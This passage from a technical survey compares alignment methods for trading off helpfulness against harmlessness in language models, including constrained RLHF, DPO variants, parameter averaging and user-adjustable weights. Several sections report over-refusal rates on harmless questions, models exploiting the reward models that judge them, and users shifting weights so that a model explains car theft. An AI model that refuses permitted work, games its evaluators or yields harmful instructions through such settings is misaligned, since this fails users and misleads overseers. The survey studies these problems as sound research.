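| RAD, equal weights | 92% (± 5) | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| RAD, weight near a single rank | 88% (± 10) | 39.6% / 31.8% |
| RAD, weight rising towards the worst ranks | 96% (± 1) | 30.4% / 20.7% |
| RAD, weight only on the worst ranks | 97% (± 0) | 28.6% / 24.9% |

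Equal weights were no better than Safe RLHF, so comparing the whole distribution didn't help by itself, and the benefit came from emphasising the worst responses. Putting weight only on the worst responses produced a policy with a higher average cost than Safe RLHF's and usually a lower reward. The version with rising weights was about as helpful as Safe RLHF. Differences of a few points on HarmBench aren't reliable, because results varied by several points between runs.

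### Constraints without reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF takes a lot of memory because it needs a reward model, a cost model and a policy. Several methods use DPO to simplify this, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) compares the main ones. Constrained DPO, introduced in 2024, still trains the reward and cost models, but uses them to relabel each pair of responses according to *r* − λ*c* and then runs ordinary DPO on the new labels.

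SafeDPO, from 2025, trains only the policy. It starts from the helpfulness comparisons and reverses any in which the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe. In the locked-house example, this makes both the careful answer and the refusal rank above the full instructions. The careful answer still ranks above the refusal, because both are safe and it is more helpful, so it comes first without anyone choosing a trade-off weight. But SafeDPO doesn't weigh how unsafe or how helpful a response is, so a slightly unsafe answer loses to any safe one, even if the safe one is useless.

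In their own method, Du and colleagues first train a helpful model with DPO, then train the final policy on the harmlessness comparisons. This works because the best policy for *r* − λ*c* is the best policy for helpfulness alone, with each response's probability multiplied by exp(−λ*c*/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one. The second-stage loss simplifies to ordinary DPO with the helpful model as the starting model and β/λ in place of β. In the earlier example with β at 1, the helpful model would give the full instructions 87% of the time, and the second stage would reduce this to 29%.

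In theory, the method then estimates the policy's average cost from human safety labels, adjusts λ and trains again. Because new labels are expensive, the team mostly used fixed values of λ from 1 to 4, which brings back the problem of choosing a weight. They also tried adjusting λ with a cost model that Dai and colleagues had released, which improved the results after less than an hour of extra training. But both versions did worse than the third-round Safe RLHF model on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts.

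### A fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep reinforcement learning but stop updating the multiplier. When the average cost exceeds the limit, they subtract the excess multiplied by a fixed penalty. They prove that if rewards lie between zero and some maximum, a penalty of at least that maximum divided by ε keeps the average cost within ε of the limit. For a maximum reward of 10 and an ε of 0.1, this guarantee requires a penalty of at least 100. In practice, they choose a moderate value by experiment.

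This resembles RePO, but RePO removes negative costs before averaging, while Pandit and colleagues apply the cut-off to the average. In the locked-house example, any fixed penalty above 0.5 gives the same policy as the Lagrangian method, which is to give full instructions a quarter of the time. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety on average, not for each response. Their costs come from a classifier and lie between 0 and 1, which restricts how much a safe response can offset an unsafe one. With a limit of 0.1, it would take nine perfectly safe responses to offset one that is certainly unsafe.

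They introduced the classifier because they found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming words. In one example, a user writing a novel asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The response says this is impossible without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith or waiting, but the cost model labelled it unsafe. An error like this would make the constraint push a policy away from careful answers and towards refusals.

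Pandit and colleagues partly blame the training data, arguing that comparisons outnumber safety labels as the number of responses grows. This explanation is doubtful, because Dai and colleagues' loss includes both responses' safety labels in every comparison, so the number of label terms grows as fast as the number of comparisons.

People compared the new policy with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks. The new policy won 54% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness, with ties counted as half a win. Since the team changed both the cost model and the penalty, the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

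### Applying the multiplier when the model answers

A developer can also apply the constraint without training the policy. In Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, or LARA, Chittepu and colleagues sample several responses from an unchanged model and return the one with the highest *r* − λ*c*. To find λ, they score sample responses to a small set of prompts and search for the value at which the estimated average cost meets the limit. If the limit changes, the developer only has to repeat this quick search, but every answer requires generating and scoring several candidates.

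For Llama 3.2 3B, the search gave a multiplier of 0.6. On 1,024 test prompts, with Dai and colleagues' released models as judges, LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Ignoring cost made the responses much more harmful, while raising the multiplier to 2 made them less helpful and only slightly safer. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed between the three settings. The correlation between its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings was 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the released models, so both ratings may have reflected overall quality. Safe RLHF gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness under both kinds of judge.

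## Averaging the parameters of separately trained models

Parameter interpolation also lets a developer change the trade-off without retraining, but unlike LARA it needs only one response per question. The developer trains one copy of a model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, averages their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and runs the result as a single model.

### How rewarded soups work

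Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, developed this method for reinforcement learning. Their objection to the weighted sum is practical. Each trade-off weight needs its own training run, and a small change in what users want can change the best policy a lot, so covering the whole range takes many runs. Their method needs only one run per reward:

1. Take a model that already follows instructions, and train a separate copy of it on each reward.
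2. Average the copies' parameters in various proportions, and test each average on prompts held back from training.
3. Keep the average that does best by the user's own standard.

With two rewards, the averaged parameters are

$$\theta_\lambda = \lambda\,\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_2$$

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two trained copies and λ is a mixing coefficient between 0 and 1. Changing λ takes no further training, so the developer can leave the choice until users have said what they want.

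Averaging the parameters of two good models could produce a model that outputs gibberish, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. But if the models differ only in a linear final layer, which computes a score for each possible next word, then averaging their parameters is exactly the same as averaging those scores, as Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*.

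We can apply this to the locked-house example by treating each response as a single word. With β at 1 and equal starting probabilities, as before, a copy trained only on helpfulness gives the full instructions (A) 87% of the time, and a copy trained only on harmlessness gives the refusal (C) 73% of the time. Averaging their parameters equally produces a model that gives the careful partial answer (B) 51% of the time, although B is not the most likely response from either copy. Tossing a coin to decide which copy answers would produce B only 19% of the time.

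### Two working hypotheses

Real training usually changes many layers, so Rame and colleagues rely on two assumptions, which they call working hypotheses. The first is *linear mode connectivity*. For every reward *R* and every mixing coefficient,

$$R(\theta_\lambda) \ge \lambda R(\theta_1) + (1-\lambda) R(\theta_2)$$

If the two copies score 6 and 2 on harmlessness, their equal average must score at least 4. The same must hold for helpfulness.

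The other hypothesis, Pareto optimality, holds that the averaged models cover the whole Pareto front of what the same training procedure can produce. This is more demanding than linear mode connectivity, which could hold even if training directly on a weighted sum of the rewards gave better models.

Both hypotheses depend on the models starting from the same pretrained parameters. Copies of one pretrained model tend to stay close together during tuning, and for nearby models, averaging the parameters gives almost the same outputs as averaging the outputs. This does not hold for networks trained separately from scratch. Rame and colleagues worried that longer training might drive the copies too far apart, but averaging still worked when they doubled the number of training steps on two tasks.

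### When averaging finds the best model

The mathematics is simple if each reward is quadratic, meaning it falls with the squared distance from its own best parameters. For example, a model with a single parameter *x* might have a helpfulness reward of −(*x* − 1)² and a harmlessness reward of −(*x* + 1)². Training on helpfulness ends at 1, and training on harmlessness ends at −1. A weighted sum that gives helpfulness a weight of μ peaks at 2μ − 1, and averaging the two trained models with a mixing coefficient of λ gives 2λ − 1. Setting λ equal to μ therefore finds the best model for every weighted sum.

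If the harmlessness reward is instead four times as steep, at −4(*x* + 1)², the separately trained models stay at the same points, so their equal average is still 0. But the equally weighted sum of the rewards now peaks at −0.6, because moving away from −1 lowers the harmlessness reward more than before. The average reaches −0.6 when the helpfulness model's mixing coefficient is 0.2. In general, each model's coefficient should be proportional to its reward's trade-off weight times its steepness.

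Multiplying every harmlessness score by four would make the reward steeper in this way, even though it only changes the units. A mixing coefficient of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that helpfulness and harmlessness count equally. A developer who copies a trade-off weight into the formula may get the wrong model, but can avoid this by testing finished models to choose the coefficient.

With more than one parameter, there may be no right coefficient at all. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters:

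$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2$$

The separately trained models end at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the equally weighted sum of the two rewards peaks at (2, −0.6). Reaching that peak requires a coefficient on the first model of 0.5 in *x*, where both rewards are equally steep, and 0.2 in *y*, where the second reward is four times as steep. Averaging applies one coefficient to every parameter, so it can only produce points on the straight line between the two models, and the peak is not on that line.

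Choosing a better coefficient avoids most of the loss in this example. The equally weighted score is −2.6 at the true optimum and −3.5 at the midpoint between the models. The best point on the line, with a coefficient of about 0.29 on the first model, scores −2.86. Linear mode connectivity holds throughout, so only the Pareto hypothesis fails.

Rame and colleagues proved a limit on this loss for quadratic rewards whose curvatures lie along the same axes. Suppose the two rewards count equally, and each model falls equally far short on the other's reward. If neither reward curves more than twice as sharply as the other in any direction, the best average loses at most 3% of that shortfall. The limit is 17% if one reward can curve ten times as sharply, and it never exceeds 25%. The result is reassuring if the models stay close enough together for a quadratic to describe the rewards well.

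### The first language experiments

Rame and colleagues tested the method on a version of LLaMA-7B already tuned to follow instructions. For summaries of news stories and Reddit posts, they trained one copy for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They compared averages of the two copies with models trained directly on weighted sums of the two rewards.

The paper measures hypervolume as the area between the front and an ideal point, so a lower value is better. Direct training did slightly better on news (0.340 against 0.367 for averaging), and averaging did slightly better on Reddit (1.176 against 1.186). Averaging needed only two training runs.

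The team also trained assistants on the prompts that Bai and colleagues had collected for helpfulness and harmlessness. This did not test the trade-off between the two, because all four reward models judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in architecture and training. The responses were only 16 to 32 tokens long, which left little room for a careful partial answer.

An experiment with generated images gives a better idea of what happens when goals conflict. Averaging did better than direct training with two rewards for beauty, but worse when the team added a third reward, from a detector of unsafe images. The detector flagged low-quality images less often, so its reward conflicted with the other two. Rame and colleagues expect averaging to do worse as rewards become more opposed, because the trained copies end up further apart.

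They suggest training first on the combined reward and then making the specialised copies. In a captioning test, adding a model trained on an equal mixture of both rewards between the two specialists also improved the Pareto front. A 2026 experiment with neighbouring trade-off weights extends this idea.

### A counterexample, and a test on three goals

Shi and colleagues proved that the Pareto hypothesis can fail even for a tiny network trained with the usual KL penalty. Their network has two layers and chooses among three responses. Each of three rewards gives one point to a different response. In the copy trained for the first response, a signal of strength 1 passes through a connection of strength 1, which raises that response's score by 1. The copies for the other two responses work the same way through separate connections.

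Suppose we want the first two responses to count equally. The best policy raises each of their scores by 0.5. Averaging those two copies halves both the signal and the connection, so each score rises by only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. No other mixture of the three copies gives the best policy either. Shi and colleagues use unequal weights, but their proof works for the same reason.

Shi and colleagues also showed that averaging can fail because of how a model stores its behaviour. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, two sets of parameters called queries and keys affect the output only through their product, so reversing the sign of both leaves the output unchanged. When they did this in the last two layers of one model and averaged it with another, the results became noticeably worse. Tuning from a shared start is unlikely to reverse so many signs together, so the test is better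 evidence that the shared start matters than evidence against rewarded soups.

A test on Llama 2 7B is more worrying. The team trained three copies for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and compared parameter averaging with mixing the copies' output probabilities as they generate text. The last column of this table is the plain average of the other three:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
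|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Trained for harmlessness | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Trained for humour | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Parameters averaged equally | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Output probabilities mixed equally | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Shi and colleagues describe the difference between 0.44 and 0.39 as a 12.8% improvement. But the humour model alone scores 0.66, so neither combination was a good choice for someone who cares about the three goals equally. Linear mode connectivity also fails here, since the averaged model scores below the mean of the three separate models on both harmlessness (0.31) and humour (0.60).

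Of the ten mixtures the team tried, mixing probabilities gave the higher weighted score in seven, and averaging parameters did so in three, including the two with the most weight on helpfulness. In all ten, the averaged model was more helpful and less harmless than the one that mixed probabilities in the same proportions. We would expect this from the one-parameter example, since the same coefficient can have different effects in the two methods. With coefficients of 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.4 for each of the others, parameter averaging also reaches 0.44 on the plain average.

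### Bone Soup: mixing the rewards before the models

Xie and colleagues still average the copies' parameters, but in their method, Bone Soup, each copy trains on a mixture of all the rewards, with most of the weight on one. In their two-parameter example, the first reward has a weight of 0.6 for one copy and 0.4 for the other. The copies end at about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71), and their midpoint, about (2, −0.58), is almost exactly the optimum.

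The mixing coefficients then have to account for the mixed rewards. A user who wants a 40:60 balance gets the second copy unchanged, and one who wants 50:50 gets the midpoint. For a 90:10 balance, the formula gives coefficients of 2.5 and −1.5, which extrapolate well beyond the two models instead of averaging them. To limit this extrapolation, a developer can put more weight on each copy's main reward. Xie and colleagues use short trial runs to choose a weight of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

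On Llama 2 7B, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, Bone Soup reached a hypervolume of 1.24 (higher is better), compared with 1.06 for rewarded soups and 1.08 for mixing output probabilities. Some of the gain may come from an extra step that pushes the merged model further from the starting model. The team used only automatic judges, so it is unclear whether people would notice the difference.

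Bone Soup also requires the developer to put helpfulness and harmlessness scores on a common scale during training, because it adds them together from the beginning. Rewarded soups avoids this by training each copy of the model on only one score.

### Preference vectors

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, add parameter changes together where rewarded soups average them. With the PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons, they train four copies of a model by DPO. One copy learns to prefer the more helpful response and another, from the same pairs with the labels swapped, the less helpful one. The last two do the same for harmlessness. Subtracting the unhelpful copy's parameters from the helpful copy's gives a helpfulness vector φ, and the harmlessness vector comes from the other two copies. The final model is

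$$\theta = \theta_{\text{start}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{harmless}}\,\phi_{\text{harmless}}$$

The two coefficients η don't have to sum to one, so a developer can apply both changes at full strength, whereas an equal average would apply each copy's change at half strength. Negative coefficients make the model less helpful or more harmful.

The team set both coefficients to 1 and compared the result with a rewarded soup and with Safe RLHF. The GPT-4o scores and refusal rates below are for Llama 3.1 8B. In the human evaluation, people ranked the methods' answers to a sample of the test questions.

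| Method | GPT-4o: helpfulness / harmlessness | Harmless questions refused | Human win rate: helpfulness / harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 5.81 / 8.60 | 18.9% | 38.4% / 58.6% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.94 / 8.44 | 21.2% | 31.8% / 55.0% |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 / 8.04 | 10.1% | 77.5% / 52.2% |

Preference vectors made the model much more helpful, as judged by people, but somewhat less harmless. The rewarded soup, this time built from a real helpfulness–harmlessness pair, performed about as well as Safe RLHF. According to the reward and cost models released by Dai and colleagues, the soup was better than Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but worse on both for Llama 3.2 3B.

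The lower refusal rate is probably due more to DPO than to the vectors. The soup and Safe RLHF both used reinforcement learning instead. When Liang and colleagues built preference vectors from copies trained by reinforcement learning, the 8B model refused 69.8% of harmless questions. Those vectors were also unstable. The helpfulness vectors from runs with different random seeds had an average cosine similarity of only 0.26 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.999 for DPO.

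Training the unhelpful and harmful copies seems to help. With only the helpful and harmless copies, the 8B model's harmlessness score was 1.27 on the released cost model's scale, compared with 3.25 for the full method. But subtracting a copy that has moved in roughly the opposite direction also makes the vector longer, by a factor of about 1.8 if both copies moved equally far. Liang and colleagues would have had to compare vectors of equal length to tell how much of the gain came from the added length.

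They also added vectors for honesty and psychological support to the 3B model. Both improved, but helpfulness fell from 1.39 to 1.01 and harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.67. Adding a goal doesn't require retraining the earlier copies, but it can still weaken their effects.

### Merging in practice, and whether safety survives

At least one commercial developer merges models routinely. *Command A* (2025), the report on Cohere's language model for businesses, describes training separate experts for areas such as code and languages, then merging them into one model. Cohere also averaged the best two or three code models from runs that differed only in their random seed. The merged model was a better starting point for further training and made reinforcement learning more stable. After reinforcement learning, Cohere merged the code model with the version it had started from. For the multilingual expert,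 averaging over seeds gave a slight gain after imitation training but none after preference tuning.

Success in merging models trained for skills such as coding and Korean is weak evidence that merging helpful and harmless models will work, because those skills rarely call for opposite answers to the same prompt. The evidence on safety is mixed. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends merging as an aid to alignment that takes little compute, but warns that a merged model's safety may vary with its capabilities. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) cites cases in which merging improved safety. It also criticises earlier work on safety-aware merging for covering a narrow range of models or skills and for using fixed tests, which can miss attacks that adapt to the model.

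Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged two models that were both meant to be safer. They trained one copy of Google's Gemma 3 1B to rate the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and another to refuse jailbreaks. Then they averaged the two equally:

| Model | Harm level rated correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
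|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to rate harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Equal average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |

The averaged model kept nearly all of its ability to refuse but lost most of its ability to rate. Three more elaborate merging methods did no better, with at most 12.9% of ratings correct. The two sets of parameter changes were almost perpendicular, so they weren't cancelling each other out. But the refusal copy had trained on about 262,000 examples and the rating copy on about 9,000, and in every layer the refusal copy's parameters had changed four to five times as much. Averaging halved both sets of changes, so the refusal changes still dominated.

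Choudhary and colleagues then retrained the refusal copy on only 9,000 examples. The new average refused 58.8% of jailbreaks and still rated only 10.5% of prompts correctly, so unequal amounts of data can't be the whole explanation. The starting model almost never gave a correct rating, and half of the rating copy's change may have been too little to teach the skill. They tested only equal coefficients on one small model, and they suggest rescaling the two changes to the same size before merging.

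## Trade-off weights chosen after training

Averaging parameters is one of several methods that let a developer choose the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness after training. These methods differ mainly in where they apply the trade-off weight, which can be in the training loss, the prompt, the model's parameters, or the calculation that picks each next word.

These methods usually give helpfulness a weight of *w* and harmlessness a weight of 1 − *w*, which is equivalent to a trade-off weight of (1 − *w*)/*w* on cost. In the locked-house example, the full instructions (A) score highest when *w* is above 2/3, the careful partial answer (B) when *w* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the refusal (C) when *w* is below 1/3.

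### In the loss: one model per weight

A developer can train a separate model for each of several weights and let people choose among the models. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation this takes with multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO). MODPO trains each model using helpfulness comparisons, a reward model trained on harmlessness comparisons, and a value of *w*.

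The aim is to maximise *wr* + (1 − *w*)*h* under the usual KL penalty, where *r* is helpfulness and *h* is harmlessness, here minus the cost. DPO's formula for the best policy still holds, with this sum in place of the reward:

$$w\,r + (1-w)\,h = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

Annotators' helpfulness choices depend only on the gap in *r*, so the next step is to solve for *r* and subtract the rejected response's value from the chosen one's. The prompt term cancels, leaving

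$$z = \frac{1}{w}\big(\beta\, d - (1-w)\, m\big)$$

Here *d* is the increase in the chosen response's log-probability during training minus the increase in the rejected response's, and *m* is the chosen response's harmlessness score minus the rejected response's. Training minimises −log σ(*z*), which is the ordinary DPO loss when *w* = 1.

Suppose *w* is 0.5, β is 1, and annotators compare responses A and B. A leads by 2 on helpfulness and trails by 4 on harmlessness, so *m* = −4. Before training, *d* is 0 and *z* is 4, so the predicted probability that annotators find A more helpful is 98%. The actual rate is 88%, which corresponds to a *z* of 2. Training therefore lowers *d* to −1, which cuts A's probability relative to B's to 37% of its starting value. Annotators usually find A more helpful, but the policy moves towards B because A's extra harm outweighs its extra helpfulness. With *w*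 at 0.8, training raises *d* to 0.8, and A becomes more likely relative to B.

Training one MODPO model on 10,000 BeaverTails comparisons took 4.0 GPU hours, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of rewards. Zhou and colleagues trained models at six weights. When reward models supplied both the labels and the final scores, MODPO's Pareto front was at least as good as reinforcement learning's, and its models were generally more helpful and slightly less harmless. MODPO's front was better than reinforcement learning's when the training labels came from humans and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the judges.

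The formula divides by the helpfulness weight *w*, so it can't be used when *w* is zero. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) used a separate harmlessness model for that case. It also found that neither picking the nearest trained model nor averaging the neighbouring models consistently matched training at the desired weight.

### When the two goals pull in opposite directions

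MODPO still needs a reward model for one of the goals, while RACO, the method in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, needs only the comparisons. RACO computes a separate DPO loss for each goal, then finds the parameter change that would reduce each loss. A plain weighted average of these changes can improve the goal with more weight while making the other worse, so RACO adds a correction that favours whichever goal would gain least.

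The correction can overshoot and favour the goal the user cares less about. RACO therefore caps each goal's coefficient in the correction at the user's weight for that goal. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction would give the second goal a coefficient of 0.7, the cap reduces it to 0.2.

The team tested RACO's safety training on four models with 4 billion parameters each. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, judged responses from models trained with RACO against responses from models trained with two other methods that also use only comparisons. RACO won about 43% to 79% of the judgments, depending on the model, the weights and the rival method. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/166, so each probably comes from 166 judgments, and some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

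Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that a policy sometimes has to get worse at one goal for a while to reach a better balance. Their reinforcement learning method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, estimates each word's advantage on every goal separately. If a word is bad for one goal but good for the others overall, the method reduces the penalty for harming that goal.

This leniency could be risky when the goal that suffers is safety. Suppose a word has an advantage of 1 on helpfulness and −3 on harmlessness, with equal weights. A weighted sum gives −1, so training makes the word less likely. At the settings that worked best in the team's test on humour and helpfulness, the harmlessness penalty almost disappears, so the total is about 0.5 and the word becomes more likely. The team proves that the leniency fades as training settles, but says it may last a long time when the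 estimates are noisy.

With equal weights on Llama 3.1 8B, the method averaged 7.49 for helpfulness and harmlessness when scored by DeepSeek-V3.2. GAPO, another method for handling conflicting goals, averaged 7.03. A model trained on one of the two rewards scored 7.13, so the method's gain over a simple baseline was small. Tan and colleagues also report a 31.7% larger hypervolume than Rewards-in-Context, a prompt-based method, but that figure seems to come from a test of humour against helpfulness.

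### In the prompt

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, train a single model that takes target scores as part of its prompt. They score existing responses with a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model, and write the two scores after each user's question. They then train the language model to imitate each response given its question and scores, including bad responses with low scores. After training, someone can ask for a better response by writing in higher scores.

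Few responses in the dataset scored highly on both goals. The team therefore had the model write 20,000 more responses to ambitious targets, removed those that fell below a threshold on every reward, and continued training on the rest.

A user's weights must still be converted into target scores. With two goals, any goal with a weight of at least 0.5 gets the highest score in the training data as its target, and a goal with a lower weight gets a proportionally lower target. Weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness therefore set the helpfulness target at the maximum and the harmlessness target 60% of the way up its range.

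On Llama 2 7B, Rewards-in-Context produced better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness than rewarded soups or reinforcement learning on weighted sums of the rewards. It took 54 GPU hours, or 153 with two extra rounds of generated responses, compared with 623 for rewarded soups and 1,477 for five reinforcement learning runs.

The target scores may be impossible to reach, for example if someone asks for maximum helpfulness and maximum harmlessness on a request for dangerous instructions. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, raise this objection to SteerLM, an earlier method that also puts target scores in the prompt. They warn that such targets may lead to uncontrolled responses.

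Wang and colleagues' own method, Directional Preference Alignment, puts a direction in the prompt instead of a target. With (0.8, −0.6), for example, the user requests more helpfulness and less verbosity. During training, the model writes 16 responses for each prompt and direction, and learns to imitate the one with the highest weighted score. One response always scores highest, so a user can't request something impossible by choosing a direction. Wang and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B, but only for helpfulness against verbosity, not for harmlessness.

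### In the parameters

*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) puts the user's trade-off weights directly into the model's parameters. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and adds a small trained adjustment to each layer. In Panacea, this adjustment is a sum of simple components, each with its own strength. Training sets the strengths of eight general components. Each goal also has its own component, whose strength is the user's weight for that goal times a learned scale.

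The parameters therefore change in a straight line as the weights change, as in parameter averaging. But averaging trains only the models at the two ends of the line, while Panacea also trains the points in between by drawing random weights for each training batch.

Using reinforcement learning on BeaverTails, Panacea reached a hypervolume of 915 with a LLaMA-7B model, compared with 517 for rewarded soups. With DPO, which was scored on a different scale, the two methods were nearly equal (0.322 and 0.319). Panacea also produced a better Pareto front than 11 separate models, each trained at a different weight. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning about one goal helped with the other. In theory, though, a model trained for a particular weight should be hard to beat at that weight, so the separate runs may not have reached the best policy.

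Conditional Language Policy, also from 2024, is a more general framework of this kind. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), it injects the trade-off weights into a model's attention layers, which relate each word to the words before it.

### At generation

Shi and colleagues compared parameter averaging with a method that runs the helpful and harmless copies of the model side by side and combines their probabilities for each next word, using weights set by the user. The theory behind the method applies to whole responses, and the team acknowledges that combining probabilities word by word may lower quality.

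An autoregressive reward model lets a developer leave the main model untrained. It is a smaller or equally large language model that gives each possible next word a probability, and the logarithm of that probability serves as the word's reward. To choose a word, the system combines both models' probabilities and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$\pi(\text{word}) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(\text{word}) \times \pi_{\text{reward}}(\text{word})^{1/\beta}$$

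Suppose the main model, answering the locked-house question, gives a 60% chance to a word that begins the break-in instructions and 40% to one that begins the careful answer. If the reward model, set to favour harmlessness, gives them 20% and 80%, the products with β at 1 are 0.12 and 0.32. Rescaled to sum to 1, these raise the chance of the word that begins the careful answer from 40% to 73%.

*PARM* (2025) introduced a single reward model of this kind for all goals and all weights. It has some parameters for each goal and combines them according to the user's weights. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, argue that this can fail to keep the goals separate. In their model, all goals share the same internal features, and the weights determine how much to scale and shift them.

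The UniARM paper compared methods on PKU-SafeRLHF, with Alpaca-7B as the main model. UniARM reached a hypervolume of 129.16, 18.5% more than PARM's 108.95. Mixing two models' output probabilities gave 88.73, and rewarded soups gave 68.54. When the same 7-billion-parameter reward models guided a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca model, UniARM's lead over PARM fell to 9.1%, and its hypervolume was only 2% higher than with Alpaca-7B.

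### Costs and evidence

The table shows how much training each method needs for two goals, leaving out reward models that only supply scores for training. The last column counts the models that must run to produce an answer.

| Method | Training | Models running per answer |
|---|---|---|
| MODPO, RACO, Pareto-Lenient Consensus | One run per weight | 1 |
| Rewards-in-Context | One model, with optional extra rounds | 1 |
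| Directional Preference Alignment | One model, over four rounds | 1 |
| Panacea | One model | 1 |
| Conditional Language Policy | Three models | 1 |
| Mixing output probabilities | Two models | 2 |
| PARM, UniARM | One reward model | 2 |

In the helpfulness–harmlessness tests above, researchers trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, and reward models or other language models judged the responses. For Rewards-in-Context and UniARM, the reward models that labelled the training data also scored the results. A method that learned to exploit those models' mistakes would therefore look better than it was.

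Directional Preference Alignment beat DPO on both helpfulness and verbosity when its own reward model was the judge, but it was only competitive with DPO when GPT-4-turbo was the judge. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' different preferences.

A better Pareto front also doesn't prove that users get the balance they asked for. Tan and colleagues note that no generally accepted test measures how well a response matches a user's stated weights.

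### What a setting of 0.7 means

The effect of a helpfulness weight of 0.7 depends on the scales of the two scores. In the locked-house example, this weight selects the dangerous instructions, but it would select the careful answer if every harm score were doubled.

The same weight also means different things in different methods. In Rewards-in-Context, a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness sets the helpfulness target to its maximum. In Directional Preference Alignment, the squares of the weights must sum to one, so about 0.7 on each of two goals is an equal split.

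Users may not know what balance they want, either. In the pollution experiment described earlier, people's trade-off depended on how researchers asked about it. Sample answers at several settings would probably help users more than a numerical weight, though the samples might not reflect how the model handles other questions.

### A user who wants harm

Zhong and colleagues argue for adjustable weights by comparing children, who need an extremely safe assistant, with chemists, who understand the hazards and want more help. But understanding the hazards mainly helps chemists avoid accidents, and it doesn't protect other people from a chemist who intends to hurt them. The case for letting users choose the weights is strongest when they bear the risk themselves, and a preference for shorter answers is easier to grant than one for less harmlessness.

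Even when the control over the weights works as intended, someone who wants harmful instructions can put all the weight on helpfulness. The Panacea paper gives an example in which the user asks about different ways to steal a car. The model refused when all the weight was on harmlessness, but when all the weight was on helpfulness it gave instructions and added a reminder to keep the car secure.

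Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could write harmful target scores into the prompt, a problem they say all methods of this type share. They recommend additional checks and filters. None of these papers reports a trial in which members of the public set a working assistant's harmlessness weight, so there is little evidence about how people would use such a control.

### Limits, deployers and examples

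A developer could let users adjust the weight only within a set range. In the locked-house example, capping the helpfulness weight at 0.6 rules out the full instructions. But a minimum weight on harmlessness doesn't limit how harmful a response can be, because a harmful response can still have the highest weighted sum if it is helpful enough.

It would be safer to discard any response with a cost above zero and use the weight to choose among the rest. Even a user who put all the weight on helpfulness would then get the careful answer. This relies on the cost model to recognise dangerous responses and on the developer to keep control of the system, since someone who has the model's parameters can remove the check.

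The company that deploys the assistant could also set the weight. A company running a homework app knows more about its users than the model's developer does, and can try several weights on typical questions before choosing one. Because the company can judge the answers directly, it largely avoids having to interpret the weight itself. Askell and colleagues likewise held the deployer responsible for deciding what counts as harmful. But one weight may not suit all of a company's users. Some companies might also choose a dangerous weight, so the developer would still need to impose a limit.

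Another option is to learn the weight from examples. If a user prefers the careful answer to the full instructions, their helpfulness weight must be below 2/3. If they also prefer it to the refusal, the weight must be above 1/3. The user narrows the range this way without seeing a number. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) describes a more flexible version, in which a second network uses a user's comparisons to adjust the language model's parameters to suit that user. This does not require the user's preferences to fit a weighted sum. But choices between responses the user can't rank would make the estimate unreliable, and someone who wants harmful answers could supply examples that favour them.

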